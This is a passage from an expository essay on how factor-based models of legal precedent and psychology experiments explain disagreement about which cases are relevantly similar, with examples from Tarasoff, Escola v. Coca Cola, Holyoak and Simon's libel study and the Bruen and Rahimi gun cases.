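When both verdicts remain possible but each contradicts some precedent, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision with fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. This produces a tie in the first row of the table. If the committee had repeated the heart decision for another patient with the same factors, the count would favour "no duty". Counting seems a poor guide here, because the members may have simply copied their first decision when they made the second, in which case the second adds no evidence that the first was right.

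Courts have other ways to deal with such conflicts. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) takes account of the hierarchy of courts and of decisions that judges made *per incuriam*, in ignorance of a precedent that bound them. If a court overlooked a higher court's decision, its own decision can be discarded, though not by a court below it. Our committee could adopt something similar and strike out the heart decision because nobody had remembered *Tarasoff*. It would need to check that this was why the members decided as they did. The psychiatrist might say that he remembered the case but thought it irrelevant to a harmless patient.

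Checking for new inconsistencies by hand can be slow, because *m* factors on one side and *n* on the other give 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ pairs of opposing reasons to compare. Our six factors give 64 pairs, and 26 factors would give more than 67 million. In Canavotto's method, the number of comparisons depends on the number of precedents instead. With a hundred precedents for each side, it is at most 300, so records that contain a conflict can still be useful in practice.

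### How much the precedents leave open

We can count how many possible cases *Tarasoff* settles. Suppose the patient has always refused permission, so that confidentiality is always present. Any of the four factors for a duty may be present, and the relative may or may not have an interest in not knowing. Leaving out the cases in which nothing favours a duty, there are 15 × 2 = 30 possible cases. (The earlier count of 15 was of rationales for a single verdict.)

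On the wider reading, *Tarasoff* settles two of the thirty cases. In both, the harm is serious, the person at risk is identifiable, a warning would be useful, and there is no interest in not knowing. They differ in whether the patient is dangerous or harmless. On the narrower reading, *Tarasoff* settles only the case with the dangerous patient. So even if everyone agrees on the factors, this one precedent leaves at least 28 of the thirty cases open.

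A second precedent can settle many more cases. The doctors also agreed that a therapist had no duty to warn when a patient threatened somebody but gave no hint of whom. If they record confidentiality as the reason, they rank it above serious harm, a useful warning and a dangerous patient combined, so there is no duty in any case that lacks an identifiable person. That settles another 14 cases. Together, the two precedents settle 16 of the 30 cases on the wider reading and 15 on the narrower.

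Longer lists of factors make the problem worse. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers trade-secret law with 26 factors, which allow 2²⁶ possible descriptions of a case. Under the result model, a lawyer can then nearly always find a factor that distinguishes a new case from a precedent, and the reason model helps only partly. The paper proposes dividing a case into smaller issues, such as what a firm did to keep its secrets from outsiders, and applying precedents to each issue separately. An issue that depends on two factors has only four possible descriptions. Fewer than 150 precedents would then be enough to settle every issue, even under the result model.

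A hospital could try this too, by asking first whether the relative is in enough danger and then whether the patient has a strong enough claim to confidentiality. But the doctors would have to agree on the issues before the precedents could help them. The oncologist would judge the patient's claim partly by how much confidentiality would harm his sister, while the psychiatrist would consider only what the patient himself had done.

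With the list undivided and the two precedents in place, the wider and narrower readings of *Tarasoff* lead to different verdicts in only one of the thirty cases, in which a harmless patient's sister wants to know. To decide that case, the doctors have to settle what the court's reason was. In 14 others, including the original cancer case, either verdict is consistent with both precedents on either reading, so the oncologist can find a duty and the psychiatrist can find none without ignoring the precedents they had agreed on.

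## How values change the description of a case

The doctors could work out exactly what *Tarasoff* required because they had agreed on a list of factors and on which of them each case had. The oncologist might now say that the man in the cancer case is a source of danger to his sister because he forbids the only warning she could get, so the case has that factor too. The psychiatrist knows the same facts about the man but would still say the case lacks it.

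This disagreement is about *factor ascription*, the step from the bare facts of a case to the claim that a factor is present. In *Argument Schemes for Factor Ascription*, the computer scientists Bench-Capon and Atkinson divide reasoning with factors into two stages, ascribing and weighing, and say that researchers have mostly studied weighing. The idea that values matter to this reasoning also began with weighing, in some old disputes about hunting and fishing.

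### A fox, some ducks and a net full of fish

In *Pierson v. Post*, a man was hunting a fox on open land with horse and hounds when someone else killed it and carried it off. The hunter lost because he had never gained possession of the fox. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, a man made his living by luring wild ducks to his pond, then shooting and selling them, until the defendant maliciously fired guns to scare them away. The pond owner won, although he had not caught the ducks either. In *Young v. Hitchens*, a commercial fisherman had almost closed a long net around some fish when a rival sped into the gap and caught them.

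In *The Missing Link Revisited*, Bench-Capon recounts how Donald Berman and Carole Hafner used these cases in 1993 to show that factors alone can fail to decide a case. The fisherman can cite *Keeble*, since he was earning his living too. The rival can reply that the pond owner was on his own land, and that competing for fish is not the same as scaring ducks out of malice. Bench-Capon finds that the two precedents are consistent with ranking either man's reasons higher.

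Berman and Hafner therefore looked at the purposes the judges had mentioned. The judges in *Pierson* wanted certainty, and feared that a right to any animal one had merely chased would be "a fertile source of quarrels". The court in *Keeble* wanted to encourage a trade that supplied the nation's markets. The fish in *Young* would reach the market whoever caught them, so that purpose favours neither man. That leaves certainty, which favours the rival, who won. On this explanation, it hardly matters that the pond owner was on his own land and the fisherman was not.

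A rule's purpose can also show whether a difference counts for or against applying the rule. Bench-Capon repeats a story about a Polish railway station where a sign banned people with dogs from the stairs. A peasant with a bear on a leash was annoyed when the station master stopped him, since a bear is clearly not a dog. But if the ban exists for the other passengers' peace of mind, the differences between bears and dogs are further reasons to keep bears off the stairs.

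*A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (Bench-Capon and Sartor, 2003) developed this into a general account. A factor favours one side because a decision for that side promotes some value. Much as in the reason model, a precedent ranks the winning factors above the losing ones, and we can infer a ranking of the values behind them. The fisherman can infer from *Keeble* that productive work matters more than avoiding lawsuits. His rival can answer that both men were working, so a decision for the rival serves both values and a decision for the fisherman serves only one.

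Each man has built his own theory of the same cases. Bench-Capon and Sartor prefer a theory that explains more precedents, doesn't contradict itself, and contains few preferences that no precedent supports. These tests can rule out some theories, but a preference that no precedent supports may still decide a new case.

### Choosing where a factor begins

So far both men agree that nobody had possession of the fox, the ducks or the fish. Bench-Capon and Sartor point out that even this involves a choice, because control over an animal comes in degrees. They suggest a scale with six steps: no contact, seeing the animal, starting it, wounding it, mortally wounding it and capturing it. Somebody has to decide where on this scale a factor begins.

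The hunter in *Pierson* had chased an animal but not caught it. One lawyer might count this against him because he lacked possession, while another might count it in his favor because the chase had already given him some claim. The same fact can support either side, depending on where the lawyer draws the line on the scale of possession. Bench-Capon and Sartor say that building factors this way "gives a degree of discretion".

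Adam Rigoni calls the place where a factor starts or stops applying a *switching point*. Some factors have no such point to argue about. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) distinguishes three kinds, with examples from trade-secret law:

- Some factors are simply true or false, such as whether a firm revealed its secret during negotiations.
- Some begin at a threshold, such as how many disclosures to outsiders count against the firm.
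- Some involve a trade-off. Using a secret may save a competitor time, money or both, and somebody has to decide how much of one makes up for how little of the other.

Values should play little part in deciding whether a true-or-false factor is present, but it is hard to see how anyone could set a threshold without them. "Imminent", in the Canadian guidance on disclosure, is a threshold factor. So is "source of danger", if a patient can be more or less responsible for a risk.

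### From a point on a scale to a factor

Zurek, Wyner and Bench-Capon, in *Values and Factor Ascription Arguments* (2024), offer a model of how judges who agree on the facts can still place the switching point differently. It works like this:

1. The facts of the case determine a point on a scale, and this point is the same for every judge.
2. Ascribing the factor at that point promotes some values and demotes others, each by up to 10. These numbers are also the same for every judge.
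3. Each judge gives each value a weight from 0 to 10.
4. The judge multiplies each promotion and demotion by the weight she gives the value. She ascribes the factor if the weighted promotions add up to at least as much as the weighted demotions.

If we write demotions as positive numbers, the test in the last step is

Σ (weight × promotion) ≥ Σ (weight × demotion)

Only the ratios between a judge's weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles both sides of the comparison. If a point promotes every value a judge cares about, she has nothing to balance and ascribes the factor.

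### The exploding bottle

The paper's main example is *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), which the Supreme Court of California decided about thirty years before *Tarasoff*. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving Coca-Cola bottles from a case to a refrigerator when the fourth exploded and cut her hand badly. She could not show that the company had done anything specific wrong, and another employee had thrown away the broken glass. She relied on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it.

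Chief Justice Gibson accepted the inference because the evidence suggested that nobody had damaged the bottle after delivery. An engineer had also testified that the industry's tests for hidden flaws were "pretty near" infallible, so a careful company should have been able to find any flaw.

Justice Traynor agreed that Escola should win but thought her case shouldn't depend on negligence. He argued that a manufacturer can anticipate some hazards, insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers, while an injury may ruin the person who suffers it. He thought it "needlessly circuitous" to impose liability without negligence while calling it negligence.

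Zurek and colleagues represent this disagreement with a factor called Responsibility, which favours the injured person. They use three values. Holding the manufacturer liable always promotes the public good, because the manufacturer can best bear the cost, and always demotes enterprise. It promotes fairness if the manufacturer is clearly to blame and demotes fairness otherwise.

| Cause of the defect | Public good | Fairness | Enterprise |
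|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate act | +1 | +6 | −1 |
| Inadequate safety procedures | +1 | +4 | −2 |
| Proven negligence | +1 | +2 | −4 |
| Imputed negligence | +2 | −1 | −6 |
| No negligence | +4 | −3 | −8 |
| Sabotage by an employee | +6 | −5 | −9 |
| Sabotage by an outsider | +8 | −7 | −10 |

Gibson found "imputed" negligence, which the court infers without direct proof. His weights are 3 for public good, 5 for fairness and 0 for enterprise. With imputed negligence, holding the manufacturer responsible promotes public good by 3 × 2 = 6 and demotes fairness by 5 × 1 = 5, so he finds it responsible. Without negligence, the promotion is 3 × 4 = 12 and the demotion is 5 × 3 = 15, so he does not. Traynor's weights for the same values are 8, 4 and 0. He finds the manufacturer responsible even when an outsider sabotaged the bottle, because the promotion is 64 and the demotion is 28.

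The paper adds three fictional judges, Ishmael, Freemarket and Smallstate. The next table's last column shows the nearest point at which each judge still refuses to find the manufacturer responsible.

| Judge | Public good, fairness, enterprise | Switching point | Nearest refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traynor | 8, 4, 0 | Sabotage by an outsider (64 against 28) | None |
| Ishmael | 6, 7, 0 | Sabotage by an employee (36 against 35) | Sabotage by an outsider (48 against 49) |
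| Gibson | 3, 5, 0 | Imputed negligence (6 against 5) | No negligence (12 against 15) |
| Freemarket | 2, 6, 6 | Inadequate safety procedures (26 against 12) | Proven negligence (14 against 24) |
| Smallstate | 0, 2, 8 | Deliberate act (12 against 8) | Inadequate safety procedures (8 against 16) |

For Smallstate and a deliberate act, the paper prints 16, but its tables give 2 × 6 = 12. Both numbers are more than 8, so the result doesn't change.

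Traynor, Ishmael and Gibson give no weight to enterprise, so they differ only in the ratio of the weight they give public good to the weight they give fairness. For a judge to find responsibility, this ratio must be at least 0.5 in a case of imputed negligence, 0.75 without negligence, about 0.83 for sabotage by an employee and 0.875 for sabotage by an outsider. Gibson's ratio is 0.6, Ishmael's is about 0.86 and Traynor's is 2.

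### How the five judges vote

In the paper's version of *Escola*, the waitress wins by three votes to two. (All six justices named in the real decision found for her, so the split belongs to the model.) The paper then changes the facts in three ways:

| Case | For the injured person | For the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| *Escola* | Gibson, Traynor, Ishmael | Freemarket, Smallstate |
| Sabotage: an employee caused the defect | Traynor, Ishmael | Gibson, Freemarket, Smallstate |
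| Transit: the damage happened on the way | Traynor | Gibson, Ishmael, Freemarket, Smallstate |
| Careless: she can prove negligence | Gibson, Traynor, Ishmael | Freemarket, Smallstate |

Only Gibson votes differently in *Escola* and Sabotage. Sabotage by an employee lies beyond Gibson's switching point, so he no longer ascribes Responsibility. That leaves no factor in the injured person's favour, so he votes against her.

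The model also explains which judges could sign the same opinion. Traynor could join Gibson's opinion in *Escola*, since anyone who would hold a manufacturer liable without negligence would also hold a negligent one liable. If Traynor had written an opinion that made negligence unnecessary, Gibson could not have joined it and would have had to write his own. Justice Mosk was in Gibson's position in *Tarasoff*, where he accepted a narrower liability than the majority did.

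The Transit verdict depends on an assumption that the paper doesn't state, which is that Gibson and Ishmael rank a second factor, Damage, above Responsibility. Damage favours the manufacturer and applies if the damage happened after the bottle left its control. At "in transit", this factor promotes fairness and enterprise by 4 each and demotes the public good by 3. Gibson ascribes it by 20 to 9 and Ishmael by 28 to 18, while Traynor, at 16 to 24, does not. But Gibson and Ishmael also ascribe Responsibility in this case, so each has one factor favouring each side, and their ranking of the two decides their votes. If both ranked Responsibility higher, the injured person would win by three votes to two.

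We could derive this ranking by comparing how far promotions exceed demotions for each value, but Zurek and colleagues don't propose this, and it would merge ascribing and weighing back into a single step. Gibson's promotions exceed his demotions by 11 for Damage and 1 for Responsibility, and Ishmael's by 10 and 5, so Damage would rank higher for both.

They appeal instead to Gibson's real opinion, which requires the injured person to prove that the bottle's condition had not changed since it left the company. On that rule, damage in transit removes the reason for imputing negligence rather than outweighing it, so Gibson should not ascribe Responsibility at all. The real Traynor might not have dissented either. He ended his opinion by excluding injuries that nobody could trace to the product "as it reached the market", and that exclusion may or may not cover a bottle that cracked on a lorry.

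### What the numbers can and cannot support

The model shows that this kind of disagreement is possible. Gibson and Traynor can know the same facts and make no logical mistakes, yet still describe the case differently because they rank two values differently. They can also agree on the verdict in *Escola* without noticing how much their views differ, as our two doctors did until their fourth case.

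The model is not evidence that judges reason this way, because Zurek and colleagues chose the weights themselves. They gave Traynor a high weight for public good because his opinion favours strict liability, so he predictably favours it in the model. The results are also sensitive to small changes in the weights. If Gibson's weight for public good were 4 instead of 3, he would find the manufacturer responsible without negligence, by 16 to 15. Zurek and colleagues suggest that someone who knew a judge's values could predict his votes and the reasons he might give. To test that, researchers would have to measure the values before looking at the votes.

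Two judges with identical values could split as Gibson and Traynor did because they disagree about the economic effects of liability. Suppose we keep Gibson's weights but assume that liability without negligence promotes the public good by 5 instead of 4. The sums are then 15 and 15, and he ascribes the factor. Most of Traynor's argument is about effects of this sort, such as who can prevent accidents and who can insure against them. The model can't represent such a disagreement, since it gives every judge the same table of promotions and demotions.

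The arithmetic also needs an extra rule to prevent unreasonable results. A judge with a weight of 3 for public good, 0 for fairness and 2 for enterprise would find the manufacturer responsible for an outsider's sabotage, by 24 to 20, but not for its own proven negligence, by 3 to 8. Zurek and colleagues rule this out with a consistency requirement, under which a judge who ascribes a factor at one point must also ascribe it at every point that favours the same side more strongly. The requirement is reasonable, but it does not follow from the weighing itself.

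Smallstate is a harder case. By the paper's figures, he ascribes Damage by 48 to 20 wherever the damage happened, even at the factory. Taken literally, this means he says the bottle broke after leaving the manufacturer's control even when everyone agrees that it didn't. That would be a factual error, which no opinion about enterprise could excuse. We could read the factor more loosely, as the claim that the manufacturer should not be held responsible for the damage, but that claim is nearly a verdict.

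Responsibility has the same problem, because the paper defines a manufacturer as responsible if it "is held liable for the defect". Values unsurprisingly affect a description that already contains so much of the conclusion. The model would be more informative if applied to a word like "imminent", which people can use to describe a risk before deciding what anyone should do about it.

### Whether the patient is a danger to his sister

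We can apply the same method to the oncologist's claim about her patient. Suppose she has conceded every other point. She accepts the narrower reading of *Tarasoff*, on which the four factors for a duty rank above confidentiality only when all four are present. The sister has said that she wants to know about any disease in the family. The two doctors disagree only about whether a man who forbids a warning is a source of danger.

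Suppose that calling him one promotes the safety of relatives by 3 and demotes fairness to the patient by 2, since he did nothing to cause the mutation. If the oncologist gives safety a weight of 6 and fairness a weight of 4, safety outweighs fairness by 18 to 8, and she ascribes the factor. If the psychiatrist's weights are 4 and 8, fairness outweighs safety by 16 to 12, and he does not ascribe it. These numbers, like Smallstate's, are invented. For the oncologist, all four factors are now present and only confidentiality weighs against them, so *Tarasoff* requires a warning. For the psychiatrist, one factor is missing, so he may decide either way, even though he accepts the same precedent, recorded reason and ranking as the oncologist.

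The psychiatrist may suspect that the oncologist chose the description to get the verdict she wanted. He can use the consistency requirement to check. If forbidding a warning is enough to make a patient dangerous, then lying to a sister who asks about the illness or hiding a letter from the clinic is certainly enough too. The oncologist will probably accept all of this. He could then look for her switching point by asking about a patient who forbids nothing but keeps putting off the conversation. She may not know where that point is until he asks.

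Earlier decisions can limit where either of them puts it. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* describes Rigoni's proposal, in which each precedent marks off part of a scale where a factor definitely applies or definitely doesn't. Suppose the committee has held that the man with tuberculosis was a source of danger to his wife, and that the man cured of syphilis was no danger to his sister. The cancer patient falls between them, so each doctor can still follow his or her own values there. More decisions would narrow the gap. But Zurek and colleagues admit that precedents may conflict at the same point on a scale, because judges with different values decided them, and leave this problem for later work.

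Rigoni (2024), in *Toward representing interpretation in factor-based models of precedent*, explores the idea that a precedent binds a court only to what every reasonable interpretation of it compels. On this view, if the psychiatrist's use of "danger" is reasonable, *Tarasoff* doesn't compel a warning to the sister, even from the oncologist's point of view. Neither doctor could use a disputed description to bind the other, though somebody would have to decide which descriptions are reasonable. To show that the precedent requires a warning, the oncologist would have to convince the committee that no reasonable person could deny that the patient endangers his sister, which is much harder than arguing that he does.

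## Evidence from experiments and courts

The oncologist and the psychiatrist are invented, as are the weights that led them to describe the same patient differently. To test whether real people with different values see different similarities in the same cases, psychologists, political scientists and lawyers have found out what people value and then asked them about cases, mostly legal disputes. People often see a likeness where it helps the side they favour. It is harder to tell whether they favour that side because of the features they value or had already chosen it before noticing those features.

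### Precedents with welcome outcomes

Braman and Nelson (2007), in *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?*, proposed that political attitudes affect legal judgments partly by changing how similar two cases seem. They tested this in two experiments, one with undergraduates and one with both undergraduates and law students. Participants read a mock newspaper article that described a dispute over unlawful discrimination (the target case) and a case cited as precedent (the source case).

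In both experiments, participants were more likely to find the source case analogous if its outcome supported the result they wanted in the new dispute. Braman and Nelson had predicted that this effect would be greatest when the two cases were moderately similar on objective measures, and both experiments gave some support for this. The prediction makes sense because someone who dislikes a precedent has few differences to cite if the cases are nearly identical, and someone who likes it has few similarities to cite if they share almost nothing. Moderately similar cases give both people something real to cite. The cancer case shares three of the four features that favoured a warning in *Tarasoff*, so it is probably in the range where people's preferences have the most influence.

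The law students viewed the cases somewhat differently from the undergraduates, but their training did not appear to weaken the effect.

This is good evidence that attitudes affect perceived similarity, but perhaps not in the way the sceptics about analogy meant. They argued that people need values to pick out the features that matter, whereas Braman and Nelson found that people respond to the precedent's outcome, which is not one of the facts that the two cases share. Suppose the psychiatrist hears about an old case of inherited kidney disease at another hospital. If he is told that the doctors there warned the patient's brother, he finds the case quite unlike his own, but if he is told that they kept silent, he finds it very similar. His opinion about what harmless patients may keep private can't explain this, because the kidney patient was equally harmless either way. He seems to just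 want the precedent on his side.

He has a partial defence, however, because an outcome can be evidence about facts that nobody mentioned. If sensible doctors broke a confidence, he may suspect they had an unusual reason, such as the patient having lied when his brother asked about the disease. He could then reasonably treat the case as less typical than it sounds.

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues make a different objection in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016). In the discrimination dispute, the principle against discrimination conflicted with the principle of free speech, and a judge may properly rely on her view of how the two fit together. Her values then affect her answer, but this need not be a bias. To show bias, an experiment has to vary something that everyone agrees should make no difference.

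### An analogy that changed with the verdict

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, studied how judgments of similarity change as people make a decision. They suspected that in a complicated and ambiguous case, people reason from premises to a conclusion, as we usually suppose, but also adjust the premises to fit the conclusion they are approaching. They compare this with the Necker cube, a drawing of a box that people see as facing one way or the other.

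In the first experiment, 54 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, acted as judges in a libel case. Jack Smith, a dissatisfied shareholder in a software company called Quest, had posted a negative message about its prospects on an electronic bulletin board for investors. The share price collapsed, Quest went bankrupt, and the company sued Smith. He hadn't known that Quest was secretly developing a product that might have saved it.

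The two sides disagreed about six points:

- whether Smith's message was well founded
- whether it caused the collapse
- whether he acted out of spite or to protect other investors
- whether he had broken a company regulation
- whether the law should regulate speech on the Internet
- whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, or a telephone system, which is not

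Before the students heard about Quest, they rated similar claims one at a time, on a scale from −5 to 5. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the two sides' arguments. Holyoak and Simon based their main analysis on 48 of the students, of whom 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Although the group was almost evenly divided, three quarters rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

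The table gives their average support for Quest's position over all six points.

| Students' verdict | Before reading the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| For Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| For Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |

The two groups were fairly close at the start (the difference fell just short of statistical significance) and far apart at the end. The ratings of the two analogies diverged most. At first both groups rated both comparisons mildly favourably, between 0.82 and 1.12. Students who saw a likeness to newspapers were, if anything, slightly more likely to see one to telephones too. The correlation was 0.28, where 1 means that the two ratings rise and fall together perfectly and −1 means that one rises exactly as the other falls. By the end it was −0.65, because each group now favoured the comparison that suited its verdict and rejected the other.

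Students' first opinions about the analogies also did not predict their verdicts, with a correlation of −0.03. Their opinions after the verdict correlated with it at 0.68. So the students don't seem to have decided who should win by first judging what the Internet resembled.

Some of the change was sensible. What counts as a relevant similarity depends on the question, and the question had changed. The Internet can resemble both newspapers and telephones in general, but in a libel case the two comparisons conflict because only one would make Smith liable. This can't explain why, after the verdict, students who favoured the newspaper comparison also tended to think that Smith had acted out of spite (the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.47) and that his message had caused the company's collapse. Smith's motive has nothing to do with whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper. The students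 seem to have strengthened every part of the case for the side they were coming to prefer.

### Where the students' values came in

Only one of the ten initial questions, on whether the law ought to regulate communication over the Internet, clearly predicted the verdict. Students who later decided for Quest tended to agree that it should, averaging 1.96, while those who later decided for Smith tended to disagree, averaging −1.09. The two groups were equally enthusiastic about keeping the Internet open to the free exchange of ideas.

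Before the case, students' opinions about speech on the Internet were only weakly correlated with their opinions about what the Internet is like. The correlation was 0.24, too small to be statistically significant in a group of this size. After the verdict, it was 0.57. Students who wanted regulation and students who didn't may have seen much the same similarities until something depended on the comparison.

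Holyoak and Simon had not predicted the result about regulation, so they looked for it again in later experiments. They say they generally found it, though in the second experiment, with only 19 students, the difference was in the same direction but too small to be reliable.

The experimenters also wanted to know whether the ratings changed before the verdict or only afterwards, as students justified what they had decided. They told 30 of the 54 students to wait for another judge's verdict in a related case before giving their own. While waiting, these students stated a preliminary leaning and rated all the arguments. The experimenters then announced that the other verdict was not coming and asked for a final decision. The ratings had already shifted before this announcement and hardly changed afterwards.

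Holyoak and Simon conclude that people reach a decision partly by making their beliefs fit together. But the students had stated a leaning just before they rated the arguments, so perhaps they were already defending it. Holyoak and Simon reply that the leaning wasn't a firm commitment, since six of the 30 later changed sides. They left these six out of the main analysis. Three of the six moved from Quest to Smith, but their final ratings still favoured Quest quite strongly. Three people are too few to support any general claim, but their ratings suggest that someone can give a verdict that goes against most of her own assessments.

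### Remembering and defending a comparison

The 19 students in the second experiment rated the claims, judged the case a week later, and after another week tried to recall their original ratings. Those who had decided for Quest remembered their average position almost exactly. Those who had decided for Smith remembered an average of −1.32, when it had been −0.30. Among the 18 students who completed this part, verdicts predicted the remembered ratings better than the original ratings did. The result fell just short of statistical significance, but a third experiment also found that memories of initial positions shifted towards final ones. In that experiment, the shifts from one case also influenced decisions in a later case about different legal issues.

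A hospital committee could easily have this problem. After voting against warning the sister, the psychiatrist might sincerely remember that he had always taken *Tarasoff* to be about dangerous patients. His colleagues might remember that he had not, but their memories would be no more reliable. If each member wrote down what they thought *Tarasoff* depended on before discussing the new patient, the committee could at least check these memories against the notes.

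People's judgments can shift in this way even without strong political attitudes. In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, Simon and other colleagues report similar shifts among participants with different attitudes. Changing the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof changed how many people decided for each side, but the pattern stayed the same. When participants changed their minds about the verdict, their view of the facts changed to match.

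This is another way that people with the same values can disagree about an analogy. They may have started with almost the same opinions and moved in opposite directions because a different argument happened to strike each of them first. Their disagreement could then look deep and principled, and both could be very confident, without any lasting difference in what they care about.

Making people explain why they think two cases are alike is an obvious remedy, but it may not help. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, accept that having to justify a judgment often helps people understand a situation better, but they cite a growing body of research in which it made people worse at various mental tasks under certain circumstances. Comparing cases could be one of those tasks, since anyone who looks for a reason will probably find one, and may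 then think the comparison is better than it is.

The doctors can still benefit from giving each other reasons, because the oncologist can object to the psychiatrist's justification, while a person who writes one alone has nobody to object to it. But a person can give a fluent explanation without having seen a real similarity.

### Thinking like a judge

Even if ordinary people see the similarities that suit them, legal training might teach judges to avoid this. Experiments on this have given mixed results, partly because they test different abilities.

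In three experiments reported in *The Psychology of Legal Decision Making*, Pryor (2016) asked some participants to think about a political controversy "like a judge". They relied less on their own preferences than the comparison groups, which included people asked to think like politicians or to give their personal opinion. Even a small amount of legal training made participants much more responsive to this instruction and better at recognizing strong legal arguments.

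This seems to conflict with Braman and Nelson's finding that training made no apparent difference, but Pryor measured decisions, while Braman and Nelson measured whether a precedent seemed analogous. A law student might think a precedent less similar than it really is because she dislikes its outcome, and still follow it because she has learned that judges do.

Pryor also found that people told to think like judges were just as influenced by a legally irrelevant negative image as everyone else was. People may be able to set aside their politics simply by noticing them, but the effect of an unpleasant picture is harder to notice.

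None of these participants were judges. Kahan and colleagues think this makes most earlier experiments a poor guide to the courts, because legal training and experience are meant to help people resist the biases that the public shows. They gave 253 sitting state judges, as well as lawyers, law students and members of the public, two problems about interpreting statutes that were designed to trigger political bias in people without legal training. They also measured everyone's cultural values with four statements on topics such as equal rights and how far the government should tell people how to live.

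| Group | Number of people | Whether their legal answers varied with their values |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 800 | Yes |
| Law students | 284 | Yes, slightly less than the public's |
| Lawyers | 217 | No |
| Judges | 253 | No |

The judges had strong political differences. Like the public, they were divided by their values over the risks of climate change and legal marijuana. But these divisions did not appear in their answers to the legal problems.

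Kahan and colleagues don't think judges manage this just by reasoning more carefully. Earlier studies had found that people who are best at deliberate, analytical thinking are often the most politically polarized, perhaps because they are better at defending what they already believe. Judges score unusually well on a short test of this kind of thinking, so if they relied on it alone, we might expect them to be more biased than other people.

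Kahan and colleagues favor an explanation based on "situation sense", a term from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn. On this account, lawyers learn to recognize types of dispute, which draws their attention to legally relevant features and away from the ones that excite other people. This is close to Schauer and Spellman's view that an expert's sense of similarity comes from training and experience.

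The law students' results fit this explanation reasonably well. The students had completed at least one semester, but most presumably had little experience with real cases. The students in Braman and Nelson's experiment were similarly inexperienced, so we can't infer much from their results about judges with twenty years on the bench.

### What the judges agreed about

The study is probably the best evidence that professional training can keep a person's politics out of a legal judgment. It is weaker evidence about relevant similarity, because the judges were interpreting statutes and did not have to say which of several past cases a new one resembled. About 200 of them had answered an invitation at a judicial conference, and judges who volunteer for research on legal reasoning may not be typical.

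The more important limit is that Kahan and colleagues designed their study around problems in which people's values had no legitimate part to play, because only then would an influence of values count as bias. Their judges agreed in ignoring something that the law treats as irrelevant. The oncologist and the psychiatrist, however, disagree about whether a patient's harmlessness is relevant, and nobody has taught them a settled answer.

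Kahan and colleagues accept that judges with different philosophies often disagree when the law itself calls for a moral or political judgment. American competition law forbids a "restraint of trade", which Justice William Douglas and Judge Robert Bork understood differently. Douglas wanted to keep economic power dispersed, while Bork cared about consumer welfare. Their theories probably matched their politics, but no lawyer would say that either man was cheating, because each was trying to work out what the law should promote. Two such judges could agree on every fact about a merger and still disagree about which earlier merger it resembled.

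An older experiment suggests that the influence of judges' opinions depends on the legal question. Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci showed judges and law students research on whether the death penalty deters murder. Kahan and colleagues report that the judges' existing opinions were correlated with whether they gave the research decisive weight when deciding whether the death penalty was constitutional. But those opinions did not affect their view of whether a court should admit the research as evidence. The students' opinions affected their answers to both questions. Admissibility depends on technical rules that judges know well, while the constitutional question leaves more room for moral views.

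In experiments by Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie, bankruptcy judges were less willing to cancel a student's debts if she had used her credit card for a spring-break holiday than if she had used it to visit her mother, who had cancer, and buy her medicine. Liberal and conservative judges reacted similarly. The researchers took the difference between the two cases as a sign that judges' feelings about the parties influence their decisions.

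Kahan and colleagues point out that a person's reason for borrowing may bear on whether she meant to defraud the lender, which was the legal question. If it does, the judges noticed a relevant difference between two debts; otherwise, they were sorry for one student and annoyed with the other. Even if all the judges had agreed on the verdicts, we might not know which explanation was true of any of them.

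### Old gun laws and new ones

Judges in American gun cases have to argue explicitly about relevant similarity. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the US Supreme Court struck down a New York law that required people to show a special need to carry a handgun in public. Lower courts had been weighing the benefits of gun laws against the burden on the right to bear arms. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, told them instead to uphold a modern law only if the government shows that it is consistent with the country's historical tradition of regulating guns.

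A modern law rarely has an exact historical match, so a judge has to decide whether it is "relevantly similar" to an old one. Thomas took this phrase from Sunstein's 1993 article on analogy. He also cited Schauer and Spellman on the need for some measure of which similarities are important. His two measures were how the old and new laws burden armed self-defence and why they do so.

These measures exclude many comparisons but don't specify how exact the match has to be, and the justices disagreed about this in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024). A Texas court had issued a restraining order against Zackey Rahimi after he assaulted his girlfriend, and federal law forbids people under such orders to have guns. A federal appeals court applied *Bruen* and held the law unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed 8–1.

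Both sides discussed the old *surety laws*, which let someone with good reason to fear violence from another person complain to a magistrate. The magistrate could require the accused person to post a bond, and could jail him if he refused. If he posted the bond and then broke the peace, he lost the money.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, treated the surety laws as evidence that the law had long tried to prevent violence by people who threatened others. He also cited laws against "going armed" to terrify the public, under which offenders could lose their weapons and go to prison. Together, he thought, these laws supported the principle that the government may disarm a person who clearly threatens someone else, at least for a time. In his view, judges should ask whether a modern law is consistent with the principles behind the historical tradition rather than look for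 an identical law.

Thomas, who wrote *Bruen*, was the only dissenter. He accepted that the surety laws had a similar purpose to the modern law, but he found the difference in burden decisive. A man who posted a bond could still keep and carry his guns, whereas Rahimi could not keep a gun even at home. Thomas also objected to combining the purpose of one old law with the punishment in another, because neither law matched the modern one by itself.

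Roberts and Thomas disagreed about how broad a principle to draw from the surety laws, not about what the laws required. "The government may disarm people who threaten others" and "the government may make people who threaten others post a bond" are both consistent with those laws, but only the first would allow it to disarm Rahimi. The wider and narrower readings of *Tarasoff* raise the same difficulty. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with Roberts but warned that a principle can be so general that it weakens the right.

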